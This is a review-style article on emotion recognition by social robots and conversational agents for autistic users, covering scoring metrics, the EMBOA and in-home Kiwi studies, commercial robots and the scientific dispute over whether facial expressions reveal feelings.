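# Emotion recognition in social robots and conversational agents for autistic users: accuracy, ethics and consent

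## Emotion recognition, autism and the agents concerned

Emotion recognition is the automated inference of a person's emotional state from signals such as their face, voice, pulse or written words. Some of the social robots and conversational agents that autistic people use have this function, or their makers advertise it. A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. A conversational agent is software that converses by text or voice, such as a chatbot or voice assistant. Emotion recognition is appealing because an agent that could tell that a child was becoming upset might slow down, change the game or fetch an adult.

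In autism research, "emotion recognition" has an older sense: how well autistic people recognise emotions in others. Psychologists have tested this for more than three decades, typically by showing still pictures of faces and asking which emotion word fits. Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook (2026) call the findings "famously mixed" in *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism*. Yeung (2022) pooled 137 studies with 3,872 autistic and 4,044 typically developing participants in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of facial emotion recognition*, and found that the autistic groups scored 0.68 standard deviations lower. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished reduced the gap to 0.49, and only 77 of 146 studies had reported an overall impairment. Masoomi, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) pooled 13 studies of children and adolescents in *Emotion recognition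 deficits in children and adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* and found a gap of 1.29, but the confidence interval, from 0.39 to 2.20, is too wide to establish much beyond the direction of the difference.

Part of the gap may be due to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, rather than to autism itself. Alexithymia affects about half of autistic people and a tenth of the general population, according to *Emoji Identification and Emoji Effects on Sentence Emotionality*, and some researchers suspect that it accounts for much of autistic people's difficulty in reading emotions in other people's faces.

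From here on, "emotion recognition" means an agent's inference of what its autistic user feels, as distinct from the user's own recognition of emotions. Landowska, Karpus and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism*, a review of 50 studies, had to make the same distinction because papers on both topics use the same words in their titles. Robots are used in both kinds of research. Wrobel, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues (2026), in their guidelines for emotion recognition in robot-supported autism therapy, cite an experiment in which the robot Probo trained three autistic children to identify the emotion that fits a situation, which did not require the robot to recognise emotions itself.

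### Autism

Autism is a lifelong neurodevelopmental condition that involves some degree of difficulty with social interaction and communication. Autistic people may also focus on details, react unusually to sensations or find it hard to switch between activities. The World Health Organization's *Autism* (2025) estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide were autistic in 2021, though figures vary widely between studies. Counts from records in rich countries are much higher. *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found autism in 1 in 31 eight-year-olds at 16 sites in the United States in 2022, ranging from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 per 1,000 at the Californian site. Differences in how local services look for and record autism probably explain much of this variation.

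The variety among autistic people matters more for an agent's design than their total number. WHO notes that their intellectual functioning ranges from profound impairment to superior levels. Shaw and colleagues recorded an intellectual disability, meaning an IQ of 70 or below or an examiner's statement to that effect, in 39.6% of the autistic children for whom they had cognitive data. They had such data for only 61.4% of the children, so the true share could be considerably higher or lower; Wrobel and colleagues give about 33%. *Trends Over Time in the Prevalence of Autism* reports that between 2000 and 2016, recorded autism in the United States grew proportionally more among children without an intellectual disability than among those with one.

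Most estimates of the share of autistic people who are minimally verbal, meaning they have few or no spoken words, fall between 20% and 30%. The figure varies with the measure used, and clinicians have no standard criteria for the term, which *Interventions to Promote Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children* identifies as an obstacle to comparing studies. A child who says almost nothing may still understand a good deal. In *Developmental subgroups and co-occurring conditions among 5817 minimally speaking autistic youth*, Reetzke, Singh and colleagues (2026) used caregivers' questionnaires to sort children and teenagers who hardly speak into several subgroups, which differed widely in social, motor and nonverbal cognitive ability.

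Research on emotion recognition has concentrated on a narrow part of the autistic population. Only 17 of the studies that Landowska and colleagues reviewed tested a system with autistic children. Most of these studies had between one and seven participants. Researchers stated the children's level of functioning in six of them, and in four of those six they admitted only "high-functioning" children. Where researchers gave the children's sex, 18% were girls. A good result from such a group is weak evidence that a system would work for a child with an intellectual disability who does not speak.

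Researchers disagree about terminology. Keating and colleagues write "autistic person" because most of the autistic community prefers it, while Landowska and colleagues consider "autistic child" outdated and recommend "child with autism".

### From sensor to response

Every system starts with a sensor that records a signal, such as video, sound, the heart's electrical activity or the skin's conductance. Landowska and colleagues call each kind of signal a channel. One channel can carry several kinds of information; a video, for example, shows facial expression, posture and gaze.

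*Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes three steps. The software finds the face in the picture, detects the expression from the positions of landmarks such as the eyebrows and the tip of the nose (and, in video, from their movement), and assigns the expression to an emotional state. *AffectEval* (Zhou, Zhao and Khatri, 2025), a software toolkit for building emotion recognition systems, divides the processing of body signals into more steps. The system reads in the signal, filters out noise and computes features, which are summary measurements such as heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, or the slow and fast components of skin conductance. It may discard the less informative features before passing the rest to a classifier, a program that has learned from examples which features accompany which emotion.

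*Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a study of older drivers in partly automated cars, shows how much data facial emotion recognition can produce. A camera filmed each driver at 48 frames per second, and the researchers kept 16 of those frames. A face detector located the face in each frame, and a neural network trained on a large collection of face pictures turned each cropped face into two numbers between −1 and +1. This yields 960 pairs of numbers a minute from a driver who sits still and looks ahead, but will yield fewer from a child who wanders around a therapy room and turns away from the camera.

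Speech systems work the same way, using features from the pitch, loudness and rhythm of the voice. A system with several channels can merge their features before classification (early fusion) or classify each channel separately and combine the results (late fusion). A text-only chatbot has no face-detection step, and if it runs on a large language model it may have no separate classifier either, because the model that writes the reply also makes any inference about the user's mood.

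The output commonly takes one of two forms. One is a choice from a short list of basic emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, often with "neutral" added. The other is a pair of scores, like those given to each driver's face, for valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Research on autistic children mostly uses basic emotions, but rarely all six. Landowska and colleagues counted 21 papers on recognising joy and seven each on disgust and surprise. Five papers covered all six emotions, and seven used valence and arousal.

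Emotion categories and measures of engagement both leave out information. Researchers who studied meltdowns, episodes in which an autistic person is overwhelmed and loses control, recorded mixed states such as "fearfully angry", and a "happily disgusted" expression that was really nervous smiling. A system limited to the six basic emotion categories would probably label the nervous smile as happiness. Many systems also report engagement, or how involved the person is in an activity. This is useful to a therapist, but a child can be deeply involved in a game while anxious about losing it.

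The last step is the agent's response. Engineers use the term "affective loop" for a cycle in which the agent detects an emotion, responds to it and observes the effect. Wrobel and colleagues hope that such a loop would let therapists attend to the child instead of operating the robot by hand. In their own project, EMBOA, however, researchers still controlled the robot, and the recognition software was not connected to it.

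*The machine can say it but cannot hear it* (2026) reports that closed-loop systems almost always use arousal as their control signal because it has measurable bodily correlates, such as skin conductance. It adds that a message can deeply sadden someone without raising their arousal, so a system tuned to arousal misses the effect. Delight and panic both raise arousal, so a robot that responds to arousal alone could treat them alike. It could also mistake a child who goes quiet in distress for a calm one.

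### Where the labels come from

An emotion classifier is trained on recordings labelled with emotions. In studies of autistic children, therapists most often assign the labels after watching the recordings. Some researchers ask caregivers, and a few ask the children. Others infer the label from the situation, for example by labelling everything recorded during a stressful task as stress. Researchers can also label recordings with existing software, but the new system then reproduces that software's mistakes.

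Researchers call these labels "ground truth", but none of them is the feeling itself, which is hard to pin down from moment to moment, sometimes even for the person who has it. In one study that Landowska and colleagues describe, reports from caregivers and therapists matched about 83% of the time. In another, children's reports of their own feelings while interacting with a robot agreed only partly with therapists' ratings. The researchers trained the system on the therapists' ratings. That is defensible where a child has trouble with the questions, but wherever child and therapist disagreed, the system learned the therapist's answer.

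Autism makes each source of emotion labels less reliable. A minimally verbal person may be unable to report a feeling in words, and a fluent speaker with alexithymia may not know which word applies. Wrobel and colleagues list the problems that researchers and even qualified therapists have in determining autistic children's emotions. Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015), in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, raise the possibility that non-autistic people misread autistic faces. Landowska and colleagues relay advice to combine a clinical observer with a caregiver who knows the child. This helps, but the two can agree on the wrong label.

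The EDPS briefing notes that a facial expression may not reflect any emotion, and that some emotions may never show on the face. No rater can solve this problem, so every score for a system measures its agreement with the raters' labels. If therapists label a child's silent withdrawal as calm, a system that outputs "calm" is scored as correct.

### How to read a score

Accuracy is the share of recordings for which the system's output matches the label. It is misleading when one emotion is much more common than the others. Suppose that of 100 short clips of a child, 80 are neutral, 12 happy and 8 distressed. A system that labels every clip "neutral" is 80% accurate but misses all 8 distressed clips.

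Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of each emotion class that the system recognises correctly. The system that always answers "neutral" gets 100% of the neutral clips and 0% of the happy and distressed ones, so its balanced accuracy is 33%, which is what random guessing among three answers would achieve.

Suppose a second system recognises 60 of the neutral clips, 9 of the happy ones and 6 of the distressed ones. It labels 12 of the other 20 neutral clips as distressed and 8 as happy, and it labels the happy and distressed clips it misses as neutral.

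| | Always "neutral" | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 33% | 75% |
| Distressed clips found | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| False alarms for distress | 0 | 12 |
| Cohen's kappa against the labels | 0 | 0.44 |

The second system is more useful despite its lower accuracy. However, two out of three of its distress alarms are false, which its balanced accuracy does not show. A therapist in the room can ignore a false alarm, but a robot that stops the game each time will annoy the child, so studies should report the number of false alarms alongside any headline figure.

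Cohen's kappa, in the last row, measures agreement between two judges, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching judgements and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It is mainly used to compare human raters, and it shows how consistent the labels are before any machine is involved. Masoomi and colleagues report 0.82 for two reviewers deciding which studies to include in their analysis. In the review by Landowska and colleagues, four researchers rating paper titles for relevance reached 0.54 in their first round, on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Judging a child's feelings from a video is hardly easier than judging a title's relevance.

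An accuracy score also covers only the data the system could process. If the camera finds a usable face in half of a session, 75% accuracy applies only to that half. The share of a session that yields usable data is called channel availability, and some studies do not report it.

Test results also depend on whose recordings the researchers used. Faces, voices and resting heart rates differ between people, so a system trained on a child's recordings can use what it learned about that child when it is tested on them. A person-independent test prevents this by using only people whose recordings were not in the training data. In one common version, leave-one-subject-out, which Zhou and colleagues include in their toolkit, researchers train the system on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person. This is the relevant figure for a robot that meets new children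 at a clinic. For a robot that a family owns and adapts to one child, a test on the same child's later sessions would be fair. Studies in this field usually include one to seven children, so even a person-independent average is unreliable. In a group of seven, complete failure on one child lowers the average by up to 14 percentage points.

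## What robots and chatbots in use can detect

In most sessions with a social robot, an adult watches the child and chooses the robot's next action, or a program adjusts the game to the child's answers. The robot does not use an inferred emotion. Several makers advertise emotion sensing, but none appears to have published a test of it on autistic users. When researchers ran the sensors in real sessions, for much of the time the recording contained no usable face, gaze or voice from which to infer emotion.

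### Agents on the market and in clinics

This table's entries for commercial products are based on makers' documentation and announcements, which are good evidence of the sensors an agent has but weak evidence of what it can infer about a restless child in a noisy room. Availability also changes quickly because the companies are small and are often sold.

| Agent | Input | Output | Who or what acts on it | Availability | Emotion recognition tested on autistic users? |
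|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar | Touch sensors, cameras | Touch events | An adult with a keypad; automatic replies to touch only | University research robot | The robot has no such function; researchers tested external sensors |
| NAO | Cameras, microphones, touch sensors | Optional estimates of expression and vocal emotion | Usually an adult, otherwise the application | Sold under a new owner | Only separate research software |
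| Pepper | Cameras, microphones, touch sensors | Optional estimate of mood | The application | Production paused in 2020 | None known |
| QTrobot | Camera, microphones | Scores for a few expressions, in the research edition | A parent or teacher with a tablet | Sold to homes, schools and laboratories | None known |
| Milo | Camera, microphones, answers on a tablet | Lesson results | A facilitator and a set curriculum | Sold to schools | The lessons do not depend on it |
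| Moxie | Camera, microphones | The child's mood and attention, according to the maker | The robot | Withdrawn | None known |
| CSIC robot | Tone of voice, gestures | An interpretation of the child's behaviour | The robot, alongside a therapist | Prototype | First trials began in June 2026 |
| Voice assistants (Alexa, ChatGPT's voice mode) | Speech | Usually no visible label | The software | Available | None known |
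| Companion chatbots (Replika) | Text, sometimes speech | No separate label | The software | Available | None known |

Kaspar is a child-sized humanoid, about 56 cm tall, with a deliberately simplified face. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire designed it for autistic children, and about 300 children have used it in schools, homes and clinics, according to *Challenges in Observing the Emotions of Children with Autism* (Erol Barkana, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). A therapist runs it from a keypad with pictures on the keys and sometimes hands the keypad to the child. Kaspar responds by itself only when something activates one of its touch sensors.

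NAO, a small humanoid, and Pepper, a larger one on wheels, come from the French company Aldebaran and share an operating system. The system's developer documentation describes modules that estimate a person's facial expression, a few emotions in the voice, and an overall mood of positive, negative or neutral. The robot's behaviour changes in response to these estimates only if a developer writes an application that uses them. SoftBank, then Aldebaran's owner, paused production of Pepper in 2020. Aldebaran went into liquidation in June 2025, and the Chinese company Maxvision bought its main assets a month later.

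Recent therapy software for the NAO robot leaves judgements about feelings to a person. *Plataforma web modular para terapias de pacientes de atención temprana con autismo* (Gómez-Espinosa, Moreno-Úbeda and Blanco-Claraco, 2026) presents a web application that therapists use to operate NAO remotely with young autistic children. The software adapts the difficulty of the tasks.

QTrobot, from the Luxembourg company LuxAI, and Milo, from the American company RoboKind, both teach autistic children about emotions. The robot shows an expression and the child names it, so "emotion recognition" here has its older meaning of a person's skill. LuxAI's edition for researchers also includes face-tracking software that scores a few expressions, such as happy and angry, but a parent or teacher leads the home lessons.

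Moxie went further, using its camera and microphones to respond to a child's expressions and tone, according to Embodied, the Californian company that sold it to families until closing in December 2024. Embodied had a connection to the best-known home study of a robot for autistic children, described below. Maja Matarić, who led the study, co-founded the company but has had no involvement in it since December 2016, and Caitlyn Clabaugh, who designed the study, later worked there.

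The newest robot in the table is a low-cost "co-therapist" for autistic children from CSIC, Spain's national research council. Agencia SINC's *Crean un robot con inteligencia emocional para terapias de niños con autismo* reports that it uses AI to interpret the child's tone of voice and gestures, predicts how child and therapist might react to its actions, and decides by itself what to do and which emotion to express. As described, this is the fullest affective loop in the table, but the robot also has the shortest record, since its first trials started in Madrid in June 2026. Handley (2026), in *Un robot con inteligencia emocional empieza sus primeras pruebas*, lists speech recognition and computer vision among its components. CSIC's artificial intelligence institute, IIIA-CSIC, describes what is probably the same robot under the project name EMOROBCARE. On its project page, the institute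 lists emotion recognition among the technologies, calls the therapeutic benefits "potential", and includes long-term studies of effectiveness among the project's activities.

Voice assistants and chatbots give users much less to inspect. Amazon announced in 2019 that Alexa would learn to detect frustration in a speaker's voice after it made a mistake. OpenAI said in 2024 that ChatGPT's advanced voice mode "senses and responds to your emotions". Neither company shows users an emotion label they could correct. A companion chatbot such as Replika adjusts its wording to the mood it detects in a message, so an autistic user who writes flatly when excited can learn of a wrong inference only from an odd reply. These products reach far more autistic people than therapy robots do, but nearly all observations of sensors in use come from robots.

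Researchers have built robots that respond to the feelings they infer. Erol Barkana and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a robot estimated each autistic child's satisfaction and engagement under different settings of a basketball game and chose its behaviour accordingly. The children's low expressivity was a major difficulty. Most of the therapy robots in the table have not taken this approach.

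### Kaspar with sensors in four countries

The EMBOA project tested whether ordinary emotion recognition equipment could work during robot therapy. In its first round, 29 boys and four girls aged 2 to 12 interacted with the robot Kaspar in therapy centres in North Macedonia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and Poland. All had a formal diagnosis of autism and no other known neurological or psychological diagnosis, and the researchers sought children who could imitate at least a little. The Macedonian children were 2 to 6 years old and the British ones 10 to 12, so differences between the countries may be due to age.

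Each child sat opposite the robot Kaspar, with one camera above it and another to its side. An eye tracker stood below the robot's seat, and a microphone was under the table. The child could also wear a clip-on microphone and a wristband that measured pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature. In the games, children copied arm movements, made animal noises, pointed to parts of the body, imitated expressions or repeated vowels. Sessions averaged just under ten minutes, and many children came more than once.

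The researchers used a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a person controlled Kaspar while it seemed to act by itself, though some children noticed the keypad and wanted to use it. They analysed the recordings afterwards, with no link to the robot, so the results concern the information an automatic Kaspar would have had.

The team analyzed facial expressions with FaceReader, a commercial program that may fail to find the face in a video frame or to fit its model to it. They counted a frame as successful if the program output any expression, including "neutral".

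| Channel | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Recordings with an expression found more than 80% of the time | 3 of 52 |
| Face | Recordings with an expression found less than half of the time | 36 of 52 |
| Gaze | Average share of session time with gaze detected | 29% |
| Gaze | Average share of session time with a steady fixation | 0.6% |
| Voice | Share of session time with the child's voice available | As little as 6% |
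| Wristband | Share of recordings with an acceptable heart signal | 68% |

The wristband's 68% is the share of whole recordings that passed a quality check, whereas the figures for the other channels are shares of session time. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that the wristband is the best channel. In addition, 11% of sessions had no wristband recording. If the 68% and 11% cover the same sessions, about 60% of sessions yielded a usable heart signal.

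The quality check may have discarded some good recordings because the child's heart measures were unusual. The team computed six measures of heart rate and its variation, compared each with a range taken from earlier studies, and kept a recording if at least four fell within range. Only one of the six earlier studies covered autistic children, and another covered elite track athletes. Wrobel and colleagues cite evidence that autistic children have faster resting heart rates than their peers.

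The team recorded a usable heart signal but could not get a usable estimate of stress from it. They tried two measures of heart rate variation, which usually contradicted each other, and adding skin conductance did not make the results accurate. They checked the results against emotion labels that software had generated from the children's faces, so the comparison depended on face data that had gaps.

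### Why the signals went missing

Some causes were technical. Cameras stood too far away or at too steep an angle, and bright light washed out faces. Eye trackers pointed too high, or the room was too dark for them. Staff can correct these errors in an afternoon.

The therapy itself also interfered with gaze tracking. When Kaspar asked a child to touch their nose, the child's hand covered part of the face. Some games had children move about or hide their eyes, but an eye tracker works best when the person sits still. A therapist who reached out to help a younger child sometimes blocked the tracker. The team also tried software that estimates gaze from ordinary video, but it detected gaze about as rarely as the eye tracker did.

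The children's behaviour accounted for the rest. They lowered their heads, leaned forward, looked around the room and covered their faces. Younger children often turned their whole head to shift their attention, but the tracker needs the head to stay steady. Some refused the clip-on microphone, a few would not cooperate with the robot until someone took off the wristband, and two would not go near Kaspar.

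Voice data were sparse mainly because many of the children spoke little and several games did not require speech. A separate analysis cited by Wrobel and colleagues found the child's voice in about 4% of session time, ranging from 0.6% to 20%. The software also had to separate the child's voice from the voices of the therapist, parents and robot, and from the sound of scraping furniture. In Poland, the table microphone produced almost twice as many voice detections as the clip-on one, while elsewhere the two differed by at most 27%.

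Once the software had found some speech, the choice of program affected its estimates more than the choice of microphone. Changing the microphone altered the valence and arousal estimates by less than 0.1 on average, while filtering out everything but the child's voice first altered the arousal estimate by 0.208. The team had no emotion labels for these recordings, so they could not tell which estimate was more accurate. EMBOA measured channel availability, not the accuracy of FaceReader or the speech software.

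Erol Barkana and colleagues warn against trying to fix every one of these problems. A therapist could talk less, so that the child's voice stood out, or keep the child facing one way, but either would probably make the session less enjoyable and less useful. Their study could not determine how much of the missing data came from autism and how much from the equipment and the games, because it had no comparison group of non-autistic children with matching recordings.

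### From usable data to correct readings

The share of a session in which a robot reads a child's expression correctly is the share in which its camera has a usable view of the face, multiplied by the software's accuracy during that time. If, for example, the camera has a usable view for 40% of a session and the software classifies the expression correctly in 70% of that time, the robot has a correct reading for 28% of the session (0.40 × 0.70). In a ten-minute session, it would have a correct reading for 168 seconds, a wrong one for 72 seconds and none for six minutes.

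This calculation assumes that the child's face is as visible during distress as at other times, but upset children may well turn away or cover their faces. If a child is distressed for one minute and the camera captures the face for only 12 seconds of it, software with a reported accuracy of 70% would correctly classify about 8 of those seconds and miss about 52 seconds of distress.

A second channel adds coverage only if it is available when the first is not. Adding a voice channel that is available 6% of the time to the face camera raises total coverage from 40% to 46% at most, and by less if the child tends to speak while facing the robot. Even a perfect speech classifier would have only 36 seconds of the child's voice to analyse in a ten-minute session.

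### Practical lessons from the guidelines

EMBOA ran a second round of sessions, which brought the total to 65 children, and turned its experience into 44 guidelines. Wrobel and colleagues drew them up from two literature reviews, the first round of sessions and a brainstorming session among six project members. Several would save a clinic time:

- A child's face should fill at least 10% of the picture, which for a small webcam means sitting 1 to 1.5 metres away.
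- One camera should face the child directly. A camera placed high above the face biases software towards anger, and one placed too low biases it towards surprise.
- Rugs, curtains and closed windows reduce noise, and the microphone should be nearer to the child than to anyone else.
- If a wristband is necessary, the therapist and the robot can wear one too. Adults should avoid showing the child how to switch it off.
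- Staff should record the child's resting pulse, preferably in a room without the robot, and about a minute of the child's voice if the child can provide it.

More cameras and sensors fill gaps in the data, but each new device makes the room less familiar to a child who may dislike change. Wrobel and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They suggest one camera and one wristband as a minimum set, but recommend more than one camera where possible. Their team dropped the clip-on microphone after the first round because it disturbed children and picked up no more of their speech than the table microphone did.

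They also advise people to decide what they need to know about a child before choosing equipment. For some purposes, detecting crying or telling a positive reaction from a negative one may be enough. They note that autistic children often smile without feeling joy when left alone, so a report should say "smile" rather than "happiness". A person should stay involved in interpreting the output.

The guidelines are detailed, but the evidence for them is limited. Forty-eight master's and doctoral students on EMBOA's own training course rated the guidelines for clarity and applicability, and three experts from the project assessed how the team had developed them. No one compared sessions that followed the guidelines with sessions that did not, so it is unknown how much more usable data the guidelines would produce.

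### A robot in 17 homes

A team at the University of Southern California placed a tabletop robot called Kiwi in the homes of 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7 (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019, *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism*). Each family kept it for at least 30 days, and 41 on average. Kiwi introduced itself as a space explorer that needed help getting home, and the child helped by playing maths games on a touchscreen. The families switched it on when they liked, and it ran without an operator. All the children had mild to moderate autism and IQ scores above 70, which leaves out many of those who find communication hardest.

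Kiwi's software adjusted the difficulty of the games based on each child's mistakes, and the amount of help based on mistakes and requests for help, but it did not adapt to the child's feelings. A child who was frustrated but still answering correctly would have received harder games. The difficulty setting took more than 100 games to begin to settle.

The team later examined whether the robot could have detected when a child lost interest, in *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children* (Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2020). They analysed about 21 hours of recordings from seven of the 17 children, because technical problems had left too little video and audio from the others. One researcher marked the children as engaged or disengaged, and two others checked a fifth of the material, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.84. A child counted as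 engaged when paying full attention, responding immediately to the robot or asking someone in the room for help.

The 90% that press reports repeated is the models' AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), not their accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen engaged moment a higher engagement score than a randomly chosen disengaged one, so guessing would give 50%. A model with a high AUROC can still miss many disengaged moments once someone sets a cut-off score. The models trained on other children detected 61% of disengaged moments, and those trained on the early part of the same child's recordings detected 45%.

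Jain and colleagues also simulated a robot that would try to re-engage the child whenever the estimated probability of engagement averaged below 0.35 over three seconds. It would have acted in 73% of lapses longer than 9.5 seconds, which made up three-quarters of all disengaged time. It would also have acted in 15% of engaged spells. Engaged and disengaged spells alternate, so their numbers are about equal, and only a quarter of the lapses were long. For every 100 lapses, the robot would therefore have acted during about 18 long ones and interrupted about 15 engaged spells.

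A model using only seven features, none of them a facial expression, came within 5% of the full model's AUROC. The features were the time since the session began, the time since the robot last spoke, the number of wrong answers, the number of people present, the child's distance from the camera, the direction of gaze, and the face-detection confidence score.

The recordings made in homes were messy. The camera sat on top of the tablet, and children and parents kept knocking it out of position. Some parents turned it to the floor during breaks instead of switching the system off. The microphone picked up televisions, pets, kitchen appliances and lawn mowers, and siblings joined in. MIT Technology Review's *Robots that teach autistic kids social skills could help them develop* (2020) adds that children sometimes damaged the robot by accident.

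The face-finding software's confidence was low in 38% of video frames. These gaps lasted only three frames on average, or a tenth of a second, so the team could smooth over most of them by taking the median value in each one-second window. This would not remove long gaps like those in many EMBOA recordings. The American camera may have done better because the children were looking at a tablet directly below it, and because the analysis covered only the seven children with good enough recordings.

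The researchers' two papers reach different conclusions about whether the children lost interest. Clabaugh and colleagues compared sessions and found no trend in engagement (p = 0.99). Jain and colleagues divided each child's recordings into ten equal, chronological parts and found a significant fall in engagement for all seven children. One child was engaged 82% of the time in the first part and 19% in the last. The papers also differ on the children's sex, with two girls among all 17 children in the first and three among the seven in the second. A fall in engagement is plausible for a toy that stays in the living room for a month, but the result depends on how the researchers divided the data.

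### Models of valence and arousal from the same homes

Disengagement can come from boredom, confusion or frustration, and each calls for a different response. Shi, Groechel and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors in Long-Term Interventions*, therefore tried to estimate valence and arousal from the same study's recordings. Four children had enough good recordings, totalling 19 sessions and just over eight hours. The lead researcher labelled the recordings, and three others checked a fifth of them, with agreement of 81% for valence and 83% for arousal.

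Both labels had only two values. Valence was "negative" if the child seemed to feel negatively towards the robot, and otherwise "positive/neutral". Arousal described how actively the child took part rather than the bodily arousal that a wristband measures, so a child who stopped playing in a panic would presumably have counted as low arousal.

The team compared three ways of training a model for a particular child: on the child's own earlier sessions, on the other three children's sessions, or on both. In the combined version, the training procedure minimised a weighted error,

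ε = α ε_child + (1 − α) ε_others,

where ε_child is the model's error on the child's own data, ε_others its error on the other children's data, and α a weight between 0 and 1 that the software chose for each child. A high α suits a child whose behaviour is unlike the others'. The team always trained on earlier sessions and tested on the next one.

| AUROC | Child's own sessions | Other children's sessions | Both |
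|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Valence | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Personalisation helped a little, mostly with the negative states, but the model still detected these least well. F1 scores reflect both the share of cases a model finds and the share of its detections that are correct. The combined model's F1 score was about 90% for the positive or neutral classes, 74% for low arousal and 60% for negative valence. Negative valence is the state a robot would most need to detect, and it was also the rarest, at 14% to 27% of the recordings depending on the child.

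The combined model's AUROC for valence rose from between 0.70 and 0.80 in the first session tested for each child to between 0.89 and 0.96 in the third. Some of this rise came from the sessions themselves, because the model trained without that child's data improved too. Personalisation also requires someone to label each new child's first sessions by hand, which a family with a robot at home is unlikely to do.

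The researchers tested these models only on recordings, and no robot has used them with a child. In the university's publicity article, *Robot Tutors Read Children’s Emotions As They Learn*, Hsu (2023) wrote that the robot in the homes had detected engagement by itself with 90% accuracy, although Jain and colleagues did the analysis after the robots had left. Hsu also wrote that children learned more with the personalised model, but the study compared only how well the models matched the labels.

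Missing data affected these results too. Shi and colleagues excluded moments when the child was entirely out of view but kept those when the child was partly out of view and the software could not detect the face, or the face and body. The models classified most of these moments as negative. The researchers considered this reasonable, since a child who has moved away from the robot is not showing enthusiasm for it. But a child who leans out of view to show a sister something funny would probably get the same label as a child who wants to stop.

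## Do autistic people's faces and voices show what they feel?

A clear recording of a child's face helps a robot recognize the child's feelings only if the face carries information about them. Psychologists disagree about how much faces reveal feelings, even in non-autistic adults. Autistic people's expressions also differ, on average, from those that most raters and most software have learned to recognize, and they vary widely from one autistic person to another.

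### The dispute about expressions

Basic emotion theory, developed mainly by the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that each of a few emotions has a characteristic facial expression. Anger, for example, shows as lowered brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. People suppress or alter these expressions out of politeness or custom, but according to the theory the underlying pattern still identifies the emotion. Software that reports "anger" when it detects lowered brows and tight lips works only if the theory is roughly right.

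*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) sets out the opposing view, that expressions of the same emotion vary with the person and the situation. An angry person may scowl, but may also smile or laugh if that is a better way to overcome an obstacle. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating.

A scowl is a dependable sign of anger only if it appears in most episodes of anger (reliability) and seldom appears otherwise (specificity). To assess reliability, Barrett and colleagues use a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In studies that counted expressions, the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In studies that compared the strength of the expression with a measure of the emotion, the average correlation was 0.31. Few studies reported how often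 the expression appeared without the emotion, so its specificity is largely unknown.

The missing figure, how often people scowl when they are not angry, greatly affects how reliably a machine can infer anger from a scowl. Suppose a child is angry for 10% of a session and scowls during 22% of that time. If the child also scowls during 1% of the rest of the session, a scowl indicates anger 71% of the time. If the child scowls during 5% of the rest, perhaps because the game is hard, a scowl indicates anger only 33% of the time. In both cases, the child does not scowl during 78% of the angry time.

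Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect of only 0.13 in studies that measured complete expressions, and concluded that emotions and their predicted expressions have no meaningful association. Defenders of basic emotion theory have a reasonable reply. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues that the same data show an association up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports that, across 2,185 videos and participants in North America, Europe and Japan, people's average facial reactions to a video predicted their average feelings about it very well, but individuals varied widely.

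The best evidence that a person's expressions vary with their feelings comes from sport. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* compared what tennis players felt after each point with what they showed. The within-player correlation was 0.58 after points won and 0.64 after points lost. However, a competitive match produces strong feelings with an obvious cause, which a therapy session may not.

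Some defenders have also narrowed the theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they count voice, gaze and body movements as signals of emotion too.

Much of the disagreement is about how large an effect must be to matter. A correlation of 0.31 is reasonable support for a theory about people in general, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the emotion measure. A robot has to judge one child at one moment, and for that purpose Barrett and colleagues have the stronger case. The tennis results suggest that a system would do better comparing a person with themselves at other times. It is uncertain whether this would work for very young users, since Barrett and colleagues found that studies of newborns, infants and toddlers did not support the predicted expressions at all.

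### Can other people read autistic faces?

Brewer and colleagues filmed adults posing the six basic emotions and made stills of 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic posers. Each person posed every emotion in three ways: as well as they could, then so that an experimenter could guess it, and finally while watching their own face on a screen. Fourteen autistic and 13 non-autistic viewers saw each picture for 0.8 seconds and chose one of six emotion words, so random guessing would have been right 17% of the time.

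Viewers recognised 54% of the non-autistic expressions and 51% of the autistic ones. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with viewers' error rates for both groups. It was largest for happiness. When posers simply did their best, non-autistic viewers recognised 88% of the non-autistic happy faces and 67% of the autistic ones, but they recognised fear slightly better in the autistic posers. Viewers were about equally confident with both groups, so they seemed unaware that they misread autistic faces more often.

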